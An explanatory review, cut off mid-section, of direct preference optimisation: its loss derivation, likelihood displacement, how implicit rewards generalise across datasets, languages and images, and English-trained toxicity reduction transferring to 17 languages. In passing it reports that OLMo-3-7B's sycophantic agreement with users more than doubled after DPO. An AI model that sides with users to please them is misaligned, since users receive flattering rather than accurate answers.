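# Does direct preference optimisation generalise across languages and to images? What has and has not been shown

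## How direct preference optimisation works and what it would mean for it to generalise

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Rafailov and colleagues (2023) proposed DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler way to do what developers had until then done with reinforcement learning, and it has become a common step in making chat models. Most preference pairs are English text, but people use the resulting models in many other languages and increasingly give them images to read. The paper left open how well DPO generalises beyond its training data. For other languages and for images, the answer depends a good deal on what "generalise" means.

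### From raw text to a chat model

A chat model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Pretraining gives it a great deal of knowledge but no particular habit of answering, so it may follow a question with more questions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on prompts paired with good answers until it responds to instructions in the expected form. Preference training comes next. It uses comparisons between answers, which provide information about which faults matter as well as a better answer to imitate. Developers use these comparisons to make models more helpful and to have them refuse harmful requests.

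In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older form of preference training, developers first train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers by how much people would prefer them. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model towards higher scores. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), this procedure keeps four models in memory at once, while DPO keeps two.

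Current training pipelines combine DPO with other methods. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, two openly documented model families, go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, according to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026). *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes an open Swiss model that takes text, images and audio, and whose reinforcement learning comes before DPO. Its continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning include images, but its DPO uses only text, so anything DPO contributes to the model's answers about images has to carry over from text. The imbalance between languages dates back to early instruction tuning, which used human-labelled data that was almost entirely English, according to *Large Language Models* (2026),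 an overview for engineers. The same overview calls the evidence on DPO's generalisation preliminary.

### Deriving the loss

The derivation begins with a statistical model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose every answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$. The probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ then depends on the difference between their scores:

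$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. DPO is possible because adding the same amount to both scores does not change the probability.

Next comes the aim of training. Developers want a model $\pi$ whose answers earn a high reward, but they don't want it to wander far from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training. In practice this is the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. For each prompt the objective is

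$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence is the average log ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, taken over answers the trained model generates. It is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. Beta sets how strongly training penalises this divergence. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) explains that a high beta preserves the useful properties the model acquired before preference training.

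This objective has an exact solution. Write

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

A line of algebra turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The first term is largest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, and the second does not depend on $\pi$. The best model's probability for each answer is therefore the reference model's probability multiplied by $\exp(\text{reward}/\beta)$, then divided by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z(x)$ is infeasible because it is a sum over every possible answer.

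Rafailov and colleagues got round this by running the formula backwards. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward: beta times the log of an answer's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. Now put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both answers belong to the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. What remains contains only probabilities that the two models can report directly. Let $y_w$ be the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, and write $\rho(y)$ for an answer's log ratio, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The loss, averaged over all the pairs, is

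$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\rho(y_w) - \beta\,\rho(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The expression inside $\sigma$ is the margin, which is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. Training a model on this loss resembles training a classifier to pick the chosen answer in each pair, and it requires no separate reward model.

Because $Z(x)$ cancels within each pair but differs from prompt to prompt, the pairs determine the implicit reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Comparing the implicit reward of an English answer with that of a Swahili answer to a different prompt is therefore meaningless. A sound test compares two answers to the same prompt.

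### A worked example

A model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each token (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). The log-probability is therefore a sum over tokens, and for a long answer it can easily shift by several units. The following example uses one pair of answers and a beta of 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues.

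| | Log ratio, chosen | Log ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss | Chosen answer's probability against the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | unchanged |
| Case A | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 7.4 times as high |
| Case B | −4 | −9 | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.018 times as high |

In case A the margin is 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5, and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.474. Case B has the same gap of five between its log ratios and therefore the same loss, although the chosen answer has become more than fifty times less likely than it was. Each gradient update pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, with a weight that depends only on the margin, so the weight is also the same in both cases. Leaving beta aside, it is 0.5 at the start and about 0.38 in cases A and B.

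Case B happens in real training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call it likelihood displacement and examine where the lost probability goes. They trained small models on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and variants of "Yes" became more likely. In their explanation, training moves the model along the difference between its internal representations of the two answers. When the answers are alike, little of that difference points towards the chosen one, but it may point strongly towards an answer with the opposite meaning. The effect also appeared in a larger model. After preference training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a test set dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing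 the pairs with the most similar answers prevented this.

*DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same fall in the chosen answer's probability on held-out test data. A low loss on Swahili preference pairs, or on pairs about images, is therefore poor evidence that the model has improved at those tasks. Testing for improvement requires judging answers that the model writes itself.

### Where the answers in the pairs come from

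Preference data is on-policy when the answers are sampled from the model being trained, and off-policy when they come from other models or from people. In the original recipe, the reference model writes both answers and people compare them, so the pairs start out on-policy but become less so as training changes the model. OLMo 3 uses pairs that are off-policy from the start. For 125,000 of them, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen answer and the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B wrote the rejected one.

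DPO training can also be offline or online. Standard DPO is offline, meaning that it uses a fixed set of pairs. In online training, developers sample and score new answers as training goes on. The smaller Apertus 1.5 model was trained on online pairs, and the larger one on a mixture of online and offline pairs. The tutorial *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) argues for using new answers because DPO fits only the pairs it has, and its performance can drop sharply when the model's own outputs differ from them. But new answers need a judge, so for a language with no reliable judge, online training shifts the difficulty to scoring rather than removing it.

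### What changes between English and Swahili

To say what a change of setting does, it helps to take the training data apart. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, write the distribution of preference data as a product of three factors:

$$P(x)\;\cdot\;P(y_1,y_2 \mid x)\;\cdot\;P(s \mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two answers, and $s$ is the label that marks the preferred one. Standard DPO minimises the average loss over the training distribution and assumes that the same distribution holds in use. A change in any one factor can break that assumption.

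Under prompt shift, $P(x)$ changes because the prompts in use differ from those in training, for example in language, topic or the presence of an image. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, produced prompt shift by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. Under response shift, the answers the model now produces differ from those in the training pairs. Lin and colleagues produced this by keeping the prompts of a standard dataset and having a different model write the answers. Under preference shift, people would rank the same answers differently in the new setting.

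Jian and Yang hold the answer factor constant because an offline dataset comes with its answers fixed. That is reasonable for their purpose of designing a training objective that withstands the worst case within set bounds, but it leaves out a change that occurs whenever a model writes its own answers. They also allow the mix of groups in the data to vary, and one could treat languages as groups. Even then, a language with no training pairs would not be among the groups to reweight.

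Suppose a model's preference pairs were all in English, and a user asks in Swahili how to treat a child's fever. The prompt differs from the training prompts in language, and across many users the topics will differ too, since people ask about the clinics and medicines around them. The answers will also be in Swahili, and if the model's pretraining data included little Swahili, they may contain faults that are rare in the English pairs, such as broken grammar or a switch to English halfway through. It is less certain how much preferences change. A wrong dose is a fault in any language, but how bluntly to refuse a request, how to address an elder, and which insults are grave may well differ.

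Developers often lack native preference pairs, so they translate English ones. This adds Swahili prompts and answers to training, but each pair keeps the label of its English original. Developers are therefore assuming there is no preference shift, and the translated pairs can't reveal one. Lin and colleagues worked within English, so they could change prompts and answers one at a time. They found the implicit reward less accurate than a separate reward model under either change. Moving to Swahili changes both at once, and perhaps preferences too, so a poor score there doesn't show which change caused it.

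It is not obvious from the loss that anything should carry over. If every prompt $x$ in the data is English, no term concerns the probability of a Swahili answer. Swahili answers change only because the same parameters serve both languages. An update that makes a polite English refusal more likely may or may not do the same in Swahili, depending on how far the network represents the two languages in a common way. The trait that spreads may also differ from the one developers had in mind. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that OLMo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement, or siding with users to please them, more than doubled after the DPO stage.

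### What changes when the prompt contains an image

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Most of it is usually the text-only language model it was built from, called the backbone. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, a simple and much-copied design. In LLaVA, a vision encoder called CLIP, already trained on images with text, turns the picture into a grid of feature vectors. A small trainable layer, the projector, converts each vector to the size of the backbone's word embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the network. The backbone receives these converted vectors, or "visual tokens", along with the tokens of the user's question, and writes its answer one token at a time, as it did with text alone. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes training the projector first, on captioned images, with the encoder and backbone frozen,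 and later training some of the backbone's parameters too.

Other designs do not use the encoder's feature vectors. Xu and colleagues first convert each image into discrete codes and add 131,072 such codes to the model's vocabulary, so the network receives a picture as a sequence of tokens, as it does text. They contrast this with Gemma 4 12B, which projects raw image patches straight into the embedding space. In each of these designs, the model uses the same parameters to answer questions about text and pictures. Preferences learned from text could therefore affect its responses to image prompts, though text-only preference training did not include any visual tokens.

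Applying DPO to a multimodal model requires almost no change to the formula. In *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add the image $\mathcal{I}$ to the prompt, so each probability becomes $\pi(y \mid \mathcal{I}, x)$. The model can lower this loss without using the image, by learning a difference in wording between chosen and rejected answers.

With images, all three factors differ from the Swahili case. The prompt includes a new kind of input, whereas a new language only brings unfamiliar text. The answers may stay in English, but they describe a scene, and their typical fault is hallucination, a statement that the image does not support. People's preference between "two dogs on a sofa" and "a cat on a sofa" depends on the photograph, and swapping the photograph can reverse it. People may be applying the same rule as for text, that a true answer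 beats a false one, but applying it now requires looking at the picture, and no text pair gives a model practice in that.

### Three questions to keep apart

Claims that DPO generalises to a language or to images rest on experiments of quite different kinds.

Some experiments test zero-shot transfer, meaning improvement in a language or modality that had no preference pairs in training. For example, researchers train only on English text pairs, then test in Swahili or on images. The proper baseline is the same model's score on the same test just before preference training, because a model that was already good at Swahili will score well even if DPO added nothing. If zero-shot transfer is strong, developers can support a language without collecting any preference pairs in it.

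Other experiments test whether DPO works when it is given pairs from the new setting, which may be native, translated or about images. A good result is evidence about the algorithm, not about whether English preferences would have carried over by themselves, and it helps only those who can obtain such pairs. Within English, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, found that synthetic pairs for the new domain greatly reduced the damage from a change of topic but also made the answers less varied.

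Researchers can also use a reward model trained on English preferences to label the new pairs. They sample several Swahili answers to a prompt, score them with the reward model, and take a high scorer as chosen and a low scorer as rejected. For this to work, the ability to recognise a better answer must carry over to Swahili. It could do so even if the ability to write a better answer does not. Lin and colleagues mention a conjecture from earlier work that producing preferred answers is harder than telling them from rejected ones. The labels may still be systematically wrong, for instance if the reward model gives higher scores to answers that read like translated English. DPO would then train the language model to write such answers, and a test that used the same reward model as judge would wrongly show an improvement.

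## Does the learned preference survive new prompts and new answers within English?

DPO's learned preferences can become less accurate on new prompts and answers, even within English. Lin and colleagues tested for this drop by comparing DPO's implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same preference pairs. The explicit model is a language model with an extra linear layer that outputs a score, and it uses the same Bradley-Terry loss. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, where guessing would give 50%.

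They started from three models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B, and trained each on one of three datasets. UltraFeedback covers a wide range of instructions, HH-RLHF consists of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, and Chatbot Arena contains users' comparisons of answers from two models. They then tested each model on held-out pairs from its training dataset and on five other datasets.

Averaged over the nine combinations of model and training set, the implicit and explicit rewards were both about 77% accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset. On the other datasets, the implicit reward fell to 63.5% and the explicit reward to 66.3%. The explicit reward was more accurate in 52% of the tests on familiar data and in over 90% of the tests on unfamiliar data, by up to seven points. But it also lost about ten of the thirteen points that the implicit reward lost, so most of that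 drop has little to do with DPO's way of scoring.

Some datasets also have noisier labels than others, so it is safer to hold the test set fixed and vary the training set. This is possible with the Gemma-2B results. Each cell gives the implicit reward's accuracy in per cent, then the explicit model's.

| Trained on | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on HH-RLHF | Tested on Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
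| UltraFeedback | 74.2 / 77.7 | 56.8 / 58.0 | 71.1 / 74.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 60.1 / 63.9 | 70.8 / 70.4 | 62.6 / 67.4 |
| Arena | 67.0 / 66.2 | 52.4 / 54.2 | 72.9 / 74.1 |

When the implicit reward is trained on UltraFeedback instead of Arena, its accuracy on Arena's test pairs falls by less than two points. When it is trained on Arena instead of HH-RLHF, its accuracy on HH-RLHF's pairs falls by eighteen points, to barely better than guessing. Preference shift may explain part of these losses, because GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback while people labelled the other two. But the smallest loss in the table is between a GPT-4-labelled dataset and a human-labelled one, so a change of labeller need not reduce accuracy much. The table also provides a baseline for work on other languages. If accuracy fell by ten or fifteen points on Swahili pairs, the language might not be the reason, since switching between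 English datasets can lower accuracy by as much.

Lin and colleagues also tested prompt shift and response shift separately, using only Gemma-2B, and the explicit model did better in both tests. In the prompt-shift test, the same annotators had labelled the Reddit and the news summaries, which should hold preferences steady, but the two kinds of summary also differ in wording. In the response-shift test, two versions of Llama-3-8B wrote new answers to UltraFeedback's prompts, and GPT-4 compared them under the dataset's original protocol. Lin and colleagues plotted the accuracies from both tests without stating them, so the exact gaps above all come from mixed shifts.

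### What the loss leaves undetermined

Why should accuracy fall at all? Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, start from what the loss contains. Imagine a table with one column for every possible combination of prompt and answer, and one row for each preference pair. A row has +1 under the chosen answer, −1 under the rejected one and zeros everywhere else. If $q_i$ is row $i$ and $\rho$ lists the log ratios of all possible answers, the loss over the dataset is

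$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(\beta\, q_i^{\top}\rho\big)$$

Almost every column is all zeros, because any dataset covers only a tiny fraction of the possible answers. Any change to $\rho$ that keeps every product $q_i^{\top}\rho$ the same does not affect the loss.

Their smallest example has one prompt and three possible answers. One annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, another prefers $y_2$ to $y_1$, and nobody judges $y_3$. If the reference model gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equal probability, the loss is at its minimum whenever the trained model also gives them equal probability. Probabilities of (0.5, 0.5, 0) achieve this, as do (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) and, in the limit, (0, 0, 1), where the model always gives the answer that nobody judged.

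Which of these solutions a real network reaches depends on how an update for one answer changes the probabilities of others through shared parameters. Rafailov and colleagues trained a small recurrent network on a single pair of sequences in an artificial task. DPO moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data, while the probabilities of both sequences in the pair fell. They also trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts. A summary's length predicted its implicit reward much better in the 1B model than in the 2.8B and 6.9B models, which suggests that weaker networks rely on simpler features when they extrapolate.

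This argument can't explain the gap that Lin and colleagues found, though. An explicit reward model minimises the same kind of loss on the same pairs, so its scores for unseen answers are just as undetermined. The argument explains the points that both models lost, but the extra three points must come from a difference in how they extrapolate.

### Why the implicit reward depends on wording

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, propose such a difference. Their study is partly a replication and partly a rebuttal of the earlier one, and the two share an author, Yong Lin. To keep the mathematics tractable they assume that training leaves the network's hidden representations fixed and changes only its last layer. An explicit reward model scores an answer from $h$, its hidden representation. After one update on a pair, the score of some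 new answer $\bar{y}$ changes in proportion to

$$\big\langle h_{\bar{y}},\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l} \big\rangle$$

So a new answer's score rises if its representation is closer to the chosen answer's than to the rejected answer's, whatever words it uses. For example, if training favours "yes" over "no", and the network represents "certainly" much like "yes", the score of "certainly" rises too.

The implicit reward also depends on the tokens themselves. Training a model to prefer "yes" to "no" raises the output weights for "yes" and lowers those for "no", but it doesn't change the separate weights for "certainly" and "nope". Razin and colleagues proved that, with fixed representations and one-token answers, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of unseen tokens stays at exactly 50% however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank such pairs correctly if the representations are well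 arranged. With longer answers, the implicit reward can do worse than chance, because raising the probability of one word lowers the probability of others that could fill the same place.

This happened when they trained all the weights of four small models. The training pairs favoured agreement with a statement ("the answer is yes") over disagreement ("I say no"), and the test pairs expressed the same two attitudes in other words, such as "absolutely" and "nope". The explicit models ranked every reworded pair correctly, while the implicit rewards ranked only about 2% correctly.

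Razin and colleagues then trained six models with 1B to 8B parameters on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The table shows their average ranking accuracy in per cent.

| Test pairs | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, held out | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| Same, answers paraphrased | 57.9 | 68.7 |
| Same, answers translated into French | 61.6 | 64.5 |
| Same, answers translated into Spanish | 61.2 | 66.2 |
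| Maths, from RewardBench | 73.7 | 51.3 |
| Maths, from RewardMATH | 59.3 | 59.4 |
| Code, from RewardBench | 83.0 | 75.4 |

The explicit models did better when only the wording changed, but the implicit rewards matched or clearly beat them when the subject changed to maths or code. Lin and colleagues' conclusion that the implicit reward "consistently underperforms" is therefore too broad. It holds best when the questions are of a familiar kind but the answers are worded in unfamiliar ways.

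The French and Spanish rows give a first hint about other languages, although the prompts stayed in English. They fit the token-based explanation only loosely, because French answers share few tokens with English ones, yet translation reduced the implicit reward's accuracy less than paraphrasing did. Each test used only 200 pairs, so any one model's accuracy has a sampling error of about three points, and the order of these rows may not mean much.

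Razin and colleagues also tested the conjecture that implicit rewards do worse because producing good answers is harder than recognising them. They trained Pythia-1B to tell whether a route through a network visits every point once and returns to its start. Such a route is easy to check but believed to be hard to find. The implicit reward identified the valid route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the explicit model. The underlying language model never produced a valid route, so recognising good answers evidently did not require being able to write them.

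Lin and colleagues found no average gap between explicit reward models and DPO's implicit reward on familiar data, whereas Razin and colleagues found one of more than ten points. The amount of data may be the reason, since Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback samples and Razin and colleagues on 2,000. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives theoretical grounds for this explanation. It analyses a simplified task with two-token answers and a reward that depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ preference pairs, the error of a suitable reward model shrinks in proportion to $k \log d / n$, while DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$. DPO has to learn token probabilities that combine the reward with the reference model's own probabilities, and this combination is not simple even when the reward is. In the paper's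 experiments with GPT-2 Large, on 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, the explicit model's advantage grew as the data shrank. Developers with only a few thousand native pairs in a language would then be using the implicit reward where it is weakest.

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three answers in which the model is too simple to represent the true reward. Even with unlimited comparisons, DPO can learn the right ranking or the opposite one, depending on how often each pair of answers appears in the data.

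A more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (2026), tests reward models on diverse preferences. The implicit reward of Tülu 3's 8B DPO model averaged 55.4, against 68.0 for Skywork-Reward-V2, an explicit reward model of the same size. The two models had different training data, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to DPO.

### The gradient-imbalance theorem

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, look for the weakness in the updates themselves. They compare how steeply the loss changes with the probability of each answer:

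$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_w)}\right| \Big/ \left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y_l)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}$$

If the chosen answer has a probability of 0.2 and the rejected one 0.05, the loss is four times as steep in the rejected answer's probability as in the chosen answer's. The two slopes are equal in size in log-probabilities, so the imbalance depends on the scale. Ma and colleagues call a loss balanced if the two slopes in probability cancel.

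Their theorem on distribution shift concerns a single prompt whose possible answers lie along a line. The model's probability $p$ peaks at one point, $\mu_p$, and the true reward $r^*$ peaks at another, $\mu_q$. The net push that DPO gives to the score of answer $i$, summed over its comparisons with all the others, is proportional to

$$w_i = \sum_{j \neq i}\left(\frac{e^{r^*_i}}{e^{r^*_i}+e^{r^*_j}} - \frac{p_i}{p_i+p_j}\right)$$

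For each answer, $w$ is how often people prefer it minus how often the model's probabilities predict that they will. The theorem shows that every peak or trough of $w$ lies outside the interval between $\mu_p$ and $\mu_q$. DPO therefore pushes hardest towards answers beyond the best one. For a balanced loss, the push is roughly $w_i p_i$, which has a peak or trough closer to the answers the model already gives high probability. The theorem does not establish how far DPO overshoots.

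The proof needs strong assumptions. Both curves must fall quickly from their peaks, and the dataset must sample all answers uniformly. The gradients of different answers' scores must also be equal in size and nearly at right angles, so that changing one score barely affects the others. But transfer from English to Swahili depends on an update for one answer also changing the scores of others. The "shift" in the theorem is the distance between the model's most likely answer and the best one for a fixed prompt, so the result applies to off-policy answers and cannot be used to predict what happens in a new language. In the simulations, DPO and the balanced alternative behaved similarly once the pairs came from the model's own distribution.

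Ma and colleagues also doubt that DPO's loss causes models to overrate unseen answers. In an artificial task with 20 prompts and 20 answers, they left up to 40% of the combinations out of training, and DPO's final reward did not consistently fall. This result somewhat weakens the extrapolation argument, although a task this small has little in common with the space of possible sentences.

### Ranking answers and writing them

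All this evidence on accuracy comes from models of at most 8B parameters. Also, a model that ranks answers less accurately does not necessarily write worse ones. Rafailov and colleagues tested Pythia models of up to 6.9B parameters on summarisation, with GPT-4 as the judge, and found little or no correlation between the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward and the model's win rate.

Ranking accuracy matters more directly when developers use the reward to label new data. Lin and colleagues tested this with Gemma-2B. They first trained it with ordinary offline DPO, which raised its length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 from 5.9% to 10.1%. In each of two further rounds, the model wrote eight answers to every prompt in a new set, and the researchers used either the implicit or the explicit reward to choose the best and worst answers as a new preference pair. After the two rounds, the win rate was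 13.9% with the explicit reward model's labels and 11.1% with the implicit reward's.

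## Reducing toxic text in 17 languages with English training pairs

Training on English pairs alone can change what a model writes in other languages. The clearest evidence is *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024), which used DPO to make models less likely to produce toxic text, such as insults, threats and obscenities. All the preference pairs were in English, yet toxicity fell across the 17 languages tested. Earlier work had found much weaker transfer when models were trained to refuse harmful requests.

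### The training pairs and the test

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) made the pairs for *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, a study of what DPO changes inside GPT-2. Each prompt is text from Wikipedia. GPT-2 wrote an ordinary continuation, which became the chosen answer. For the rejected answer, GPT-2 continued the same prompt while a toxicity classifier pushed its internal activations towards toxic text. This produced 24,576 pairs without anyone ranking answers. The pairs were off-policy for all the models Li and colleagues trained, since GPT-2 had written both answers.

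The test prompts came from RTP-LX, a benchmark with about 1,000 prompts per language that tend to draw toxic continuations. Some are professional translations from English, and others are handwritten to provoke culture-specific toxicity. Around 40% of all prompts contain toxic words. For each prompt, a model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens. Perspective API, an automatic classifier run by Google's Jigsaw unit, scored each continuation from 0 to 1 for how likely a reader would be to find it toxic. The main measure below is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations counted as toxic, with 0.5 as the threshold.

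The training prompts are English encyclopaedia text, while the test prompts are abusive text in other languages, and the answers change language too. Preferences probably change much less, because most people anywhere would rate a neutral sentence above a string of slurs. That makes toxicity a favourable case for transfer.

### Results and costs

Li and colleagues trained six models from five families. mGPT, BLOOM and Aya-23 are multilingual by design, while Llama 2 and Llama 3 were trained mostly on English. The table gives averages over the 17 languages, before and after DPO. Perplexity measures how poorly another model, mT5-XL, predicts a continuation from its prompt, so a lower value means more fluent text. Diversity is the share of two-word sequences that are distinct.

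| Model | Weights trained | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | all | 46.8% → 3.9% | 18.7 → 23.7 | 0.825 → 0.807 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | all | 45.6% → 6.3% | 18.6 → 25.4 | 0.816 → 0.819 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | adapters | 49.2% → 14.5% | 19.1 → 21.6 | 0.810 → 0.812 |
| Llama 2, 7B | adapters | 55.5% → 21.4% | 14.3 → 17.0 | 0.801 → 0.756 |
| Llama 3, 8B | adapters | 64.2% → 20.1% | 16.3 → 19.9 | 0.803 → 0.743 |
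| Aya-23, 8B | adapters | 56.8% → 23.2% | 15.8 → 18.3 | 0.781 → 0.660 |

English is one of the 17 languages, so these averages are not purely zero-shot. Including it makes little difference, because even if English toxicity had dropped to zero, the average for the other 16 languages after training would be only 4.1% for mGPT and 21.4% for Llama 3. The mean toxicity score of all mGPT's continuations, not just the worst ones, also fell from 0.121 to 0.028.

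The larger models improved less, but this may have nothing to do with their size. Li and colleagues updated every weight in the two small models. For the others they used QLoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices called adapters, with less than 2% as many parameters. When they trained the 1.7B BLOOM model both ways for the same number of steps, the adapter version stayed more toxic. They didn't update every weight in any model above 1.7B, so the effect of size remains unknown.

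In mGPT, toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean and Czech. All three are among the languages with the least text in mGPT's pretraining data.

Perplexity rose by between 13% and 37%. Some of this increase may come from how perplexity was measured rather than from worse writing. An abusive prompt makes more abuse the predictable continuation, so mT5-XL will assign higher perplexity to a polite one even if it is well written. Li and colleagues also trained mGPT at five learning rates and found that higher rates reduced toxicity more but raised perplexity further. Diversity hardly changed in the BLOOM models but fell clearly in Aya-23.

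To check whether training had erased knowledge, the researchers tested the 7.1B BLOOM model on three multiple-choice benchmarks in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese. No score changed by more than 0.7 points. This is weak evidence that the model kept its knowledge, because some of its scores had little room to fall. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, it scored 27% to 29% before training, when guessing would give 25%.

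### Repeating the experiment on newer models

*Cross-Lingual Transfer of Debiasing and Detoxification in Multilingual LLMs* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2024) is the closest replication. It used the same English pairs, benchmark and scorer, but mainly tested models that were already instruction-tuned. They scored only continuations in the prompt's language and averaged over the non-English languages. They measured expected maximum toxicity, which is the score of the most toxic of the 25 continuations, averaged over prompts.

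| Model | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Aya 23, 8B | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| Aya Expanse, 8B | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct, 8B | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 2 Instruct, 9B | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Transfer occurred in all four models but was slight in Gemma 2. All four were trained with adapters, so the adapters alone can't explain why Gemma 2 did so much worse.

As a control, Neplenbroek and colleagues also trained the models by supervised fine-tuning on only the chosen answers from the same pairs. Toxicity went up in all four models. The reduction therefore depends on DPO and can't come merely from showing a model more clean, encyclopaedic English. This is probably because the DPO loss also makes toxic continuations less likely.

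Supervised fine-tuning transfers across languages in some conditions. Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad!*, trained models on 300 neutral sentences in one language and tested them in seven. The results depended heavily on the training language. Aya Expanse began with an average toxicity score of 23 out of 100, which fell by about 10 points after training on Spanish and rose by about 8 after training on Chinese. Beniwal and colleagues did not try DPO.

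In the replication, Llama 3.1 continued less often in the language of the prompt after DPO, a problem that fluency scores can miss. In one example, a toxic German continuation became a harmless one that was no longer in German, which a German speaker might not consider an improvement. The two Aya models kept to the prompt's language as often as before, so switching language can't explain their lower toxicity, but their text became less fluent. Diversity increased in the newer experiments, whereas Li and colleagues found that it fell in Aya-23.

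Reductions in toxicity may also transfer across languages more easily than changes in other traits. Neplenbroek and colleagues ran DPO on about 1,100 English pairs meant to reduce stereotyping. This helped the Aya models on all three bias benchmarks, but made no substantial difference to Llama 3.1 on one of them, StereoSet. The researchers suspect a larger dataset would have worked better, so it's unclear whether the weaker result is due to the trait or the number of pairs.

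### How an English pair can affect Korean words

Li and colleagues looked for an explanation inside mGPT, in its MLP layers. These are blocks of the network that take the current representation of a token, $x$, and add something to it. One can write what a block adds as

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j a_j\,v_j, \qquad a_j = \sigma(k_j \cdot x)$$

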